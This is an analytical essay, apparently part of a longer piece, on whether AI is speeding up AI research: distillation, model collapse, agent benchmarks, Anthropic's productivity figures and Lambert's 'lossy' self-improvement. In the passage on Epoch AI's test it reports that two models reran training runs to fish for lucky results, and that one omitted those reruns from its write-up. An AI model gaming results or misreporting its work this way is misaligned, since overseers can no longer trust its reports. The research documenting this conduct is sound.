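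Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an old one, can pass on skills that are hard to write down. It also works between models with different designs, which generally can't reuse each other's weights. In one experiment in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on the outputs of another that had learned a new task through reinforcement learning. The second model did as well as the first on that task and lost as little of its earlier abilities.

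The student model can also pick up the teacher's faults. In the self-distillation experiments, the teacher was given an article and sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text...". The student then used the phrase even when it had no text. Ignoring the first few words of each answer during training fixed this, but a reasoning error would be harder to spot.

If every model learned only from the one before, such errors could build up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse and rare material tended to disappear first, an effect known as model collapse. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage. *Reviewing Model Collapse and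 Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes model collapse, which comes from training on the output of other models, from catastrophic forgetting, which happens when new tasks interfere with old ones.

Suppose the first generation estimates people's average height by measuring 1,000 real people. It then invents 1,000 people with that average for the second generation to measure, and so on. Each generation adds a sampling error of about the same size, and after 100 generations the total error is typically ten times the first one. Rare traits also vanish, because a trait found in one person in 1,000 is missing from 37 per cent of samples of 1,000, and once it is missing from one generation it never comes back.

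Now suppose each generation adds its invented people to all the earlier data, including the 1,000 real people. The hundredth group makes up only a hundredth of the data, so its error has a hundredth of the effect. The total error doesn't get much above 1.3 times the first error, however many generations follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proved a similar result for a simple statistical model and found that accumulating data also avoided collapse in language models and image generators.

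An AI company can easily keep its original data, so model collapse looks avoidable rather than a general limit on self-improvement. Machine-generated data can improve on its source if something outside the model checks it. A program that passes its tests, or a proof that a computer has verified, contains information about what works that the model's guesses did not. Such checking is harder for work that has no reliable test, such as deciding which research question to study.

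### Patel's argument and the case for pooling

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks weak continual learning, the inability to keep learning during use, is a major obstacle for AI. In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements. A language model may do a task fairly well on its first day, but it doesn't improve over the following months as an employee would.

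Patel compares written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads these instructions and tries to play the piece, and when they fail, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. This is a fair criticism of agents that rely on files.

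Retraining is a partial answer, because it could let a group of agents learn very quickly even if each copy learns slowly. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each copy learns one useful lesson a day, and the company trains all the lessons into a new model every 90 days. If no two lessons are the same, every copy of the new model starts with 900,000 lessons, whereas an employee who learned one a day would have 90. Even if 99 per cent of the lessons were duplicates or failed to stick, each copy would have 9,000.

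Patel expects that once models can learn on the job, copies working throughout the economy could pool what they learn, and that this might quickly produce something like a superintelligence even without further advances in algorithms. So his argument is mainly about timing, and retraining matters because it may provide some of the benefit of pooling before anyone solves continual learning.

Pooling works less well for lessons that apply in only one place. If an agent discovers that one client's sales database counts refunds twice, the lesson won't help other clients, and the client may not allow the developer to train on it. Someone also has to decide which lessons are correct. These problems are smaller for a company whose agents are improving its own AI, since it owns all the records and every copy is working on related tasks. Its agents would still have to rely on notes until the next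 training run.

Opinions differ on how long catastrophic forgetting will take to solve. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers it "totally curable" with ideas from his own work, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also has a commercial interest in being right, since he cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. The experiments with memory slots and replay partly support his optimism, but O'Neill's models could not reliably keep even 20 facts.

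## Tests and company reports of AI doing AI research

Forgetting would be less of an obstacle if AI were already speeding up the development of better AI despite it. Many figures on this are now available, but most measure the amount of work done, for example in lines of code. More code doesn't always mean faster research, because the extra code may be of little use.

Faster research doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up either. Suppose a technology doubles every year, and AI then makes research on it 1.8 times as fast, so that it doubles every 6.7 months. If the boost stays at 1.8 however good the AI becomes, the doubling time will stay at 6.7 months. On the first account, the boost grows as the AI improves. To test that, we need to know whether progress has kept speeding up as models got better, and whether AI was the cause.

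### Agents given a whole research project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The human method, called SDPO, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics chips, worth thousands of dollars, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

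On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times it achieved 15 per cent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A company using such agents would have to pay people to check every result.

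SDPO is a hard comparison because it is a published success. We don't know how many human teams would have found something as good with the same resources, but most probably wouldn't have. So 15 per cent of SDPO's gain doesn't mean 15 per cent of a typical researcher's output. The result also comes from a single task, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other papers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a more open-ended goal. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model has changed in character. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit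 and separate credit for graphics chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper, acting as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

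The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, gave up on all of them and wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist. A reviewing agent rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the authors later gave. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

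Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software. The model had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had much the same weaknesses.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. The team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities at frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

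Agents do much better when a task comes with a score they can keep checking. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases of agents beating people at such tasks, including one from the AI company Prime Intellect on nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly. In a larger experiment, Prime Intellect had 18 models make 153 attempts at a version of this contest, some lasting eight days. The company isn't convinced that methods found this way would help train real models. How much these successes matter depends on how much AI progress comes from improving well-defined scores, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

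The experiment closest to the windfall test is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because METR varied only the AI, this is direct evidence that a better model can speed up a piece of AI research. But the experiment was a pilot with a single, easily scored task, and people still did part of the work.

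### Anthropic's figures

Companies can observe much more AI research than an outside tester can set up. The fullest published account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

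Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

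Anthropic also tests how much each new Claude model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting program is and don't measure any speed-up in real training.

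The test of research judgement used records of Anthropic researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

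Anthropic acknowledges that testing only moments when the researcher took a wrong turn makes the human easy to beat. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. To benefit from Claude's advice, a researcher would therefore need to know which kind of moment they were in, but people usually don't know when they are taking a wrong turn.

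Anthropic's most impressive example is a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power, or roughly $22 an hour. The agents devised the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Because the agents had a fixed score to aim at, the project was more like the nanoGPT contest than the questions Kirgis and colleagues set.

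Staff impressions support the same conclusion but are less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025, although the programmers believed they were about 20 per cent faster.

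METR tried to repeat that trial with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. The results probably leave out the people AI helps most, so the new trial is likely to understate the benefit.

People may save the most time on work that matters least, so even an accurate measure of speed can be misleading. In its survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

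### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

In a METR research note, Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much research eight times the code would represent. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as planning and writing. (Half is roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked.) If C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work, a standard formula for research output is

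Y = C^½ × N^½.

When C rises eightfold and N stays the same, Y rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83. So each researcher produces nearly three times as much research, even if AI helps only with code.

The exponent on C is the share of time researchers spent coding. Kwa is unsure of this share but doesn't vary it, although the conclusion depends on it. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, output would double, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If they had spent less, output would less than double.

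The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Small changes in this elasticity make very little difference to the result, although small changes in an elasticity made an enormous difference to estimates of how much a shortage of computing power would slow research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
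|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

This is because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, not from how fast they could write it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast coding tools will spend less time coding. They could have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, but only when the increase in code is close to sevenfold or eightfold.

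AI may also speed up routine code more than important code. In Kwa's version of the model that allows for this, researcher output rises by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7.

All these figures depend on the assumption that a line of code from 2026 is equivalent to one from 2024, which is the point Kwa's colleagues dispute most. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial from early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and estimated researcher output to about twice its old level. People may also ask for code that is barely worth having. Kwa has seen this at METR, where someone redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. And researchers may spend too much time on code because writing it has become fun.

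Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic may be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. In Kwa's simplest formula, that would make each researcher about 1.6 times as productive. Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the rise in code per person from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, because AI was already writing most of the code by then. Kwa adds that AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 would become 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

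Research also needs computing power, so making researchers more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power has an exponent of 0.45. With computing power fixed, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take researchers who are about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

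### Has the rate of progress risen?

Kwa also gives the increase in code for two earlier quarters. If we apply the same steps to each quarter, the boost rises over time.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied researcher output | Implied speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
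| Mid-2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The first account predicts this sort of pattern, in which the boost grows as the models improve. But the figures in the last two columns are derived from counts of lines of code, and nobody has measured them directly. If the useful share of that code fell over the same months, the boost might have grown much less.

Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously, but its own examples don't show this acceleration. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to show that progress slowed, but evidence for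 acceleration has to come from the longer record.

Even if the acceleration is real, it might come from more spending on computing power. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula would raise total research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend but that AI-accelerated research was not the reason.

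According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google DeepMind's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. AI could still have sped up DeepMind's research by less than the acceleration threshold.

Public records of better algorithms measure progress more directly. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines seven long-running records, including nanoGPT, the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical speed limit for multiplying large grids of numbers. Language models had contributed to two of the records, but none showed a clear acceleration. The discovery of software vulnerabilities and of new mathematics, however, had clearly sped up. METR's records run only to August 2026, and AI companies don't publish all their best methods, so a recent acceleration inside a company might not appear in them.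 AI may also have kept progress from slowing down, if research was getting harder as fast as AI was speeding it up.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the published report to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

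### The case for "lossy" self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help improve themselves but doesn't expect a fast take-off. Lambert thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because friction will build up as companies put more agents and computing power into the work.

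Some of this friction comes from the kind of research that agents can automate. They are good at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers make many changes work together. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Earlier software for automating model design attracted much excitement during Lambert's doctoral studies, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed the researcher's job. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues later observed fit this part of the argument well.

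Lambert also expects extra agents to add less and less. A researcher can easily direct three or four, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert thinks letting an AI assign the tasks would only postpone the problem, because similar models come up with similar ideas. Lambert expects people to keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, but considers this a minor source of friction.

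The essay includes no measurements, and friction alone doesn't make growth linear. If half the agents' work is always wasted, exponential growth stays exponential, with a doubling time twice as long. For growth to become linear, the useful fraction of the work would have to fall as fast as the amount of work rises, so that twice as many agents achieved no more in total. Lambert predicts that the benefit of adding agents will level off, but doesn't say at what number. If it levels off at a million agents, there could be a long period of rapid growth first.

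Lambert uses "lossy" to mean lost efficiency. If he meant lost knowledge, this would be a version of the second account. He mentions continual learning only in passing, as one of the new approaches that agents working to improve scores might never discover.

### Memory as a cause of failure

Of these sources, only Kirgis and colleagues identify memory as part of the reason for a failure. Their agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them. Both papers the agents wrote ran over the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given. The researchers' explanation is "context rot during compaction", the step in which an agent condenses its context to make room for more and can lose details. But this was only one of five kinds of failure, and the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which a better memory for instructions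 might not have improved.

The software bug in these experiments also provides a rough test of whether memory was the main problem. The team changed the agent software to reset the session whenever the bug occurred, and the agent lost context it had built up each time. This happened 14 times in the project on detecting changed data and five times in the project on personas. If lost context were the main problem, the first paper should have been much worse. It scored 1 and the other scored 2, but both runs failed in the same ways, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality. With only two runs, on different questions, this is weak evidence that memory was not the main problem.

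In Epoch AI's test, newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method from memory and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Neither knowing the idea from training nor having the paper in context was enough for any of them to match the original result. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

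Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and never improved, even though they could write down lessons between games. They see this as poor problem-solving, but it could equally be poor retention, since a lesson that a player can't use in the next game has not really been retained. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the models notes written by a good human player. If the models then improved, their weakness would be in working out what to record. If they didn't, it would be in using stored notes.
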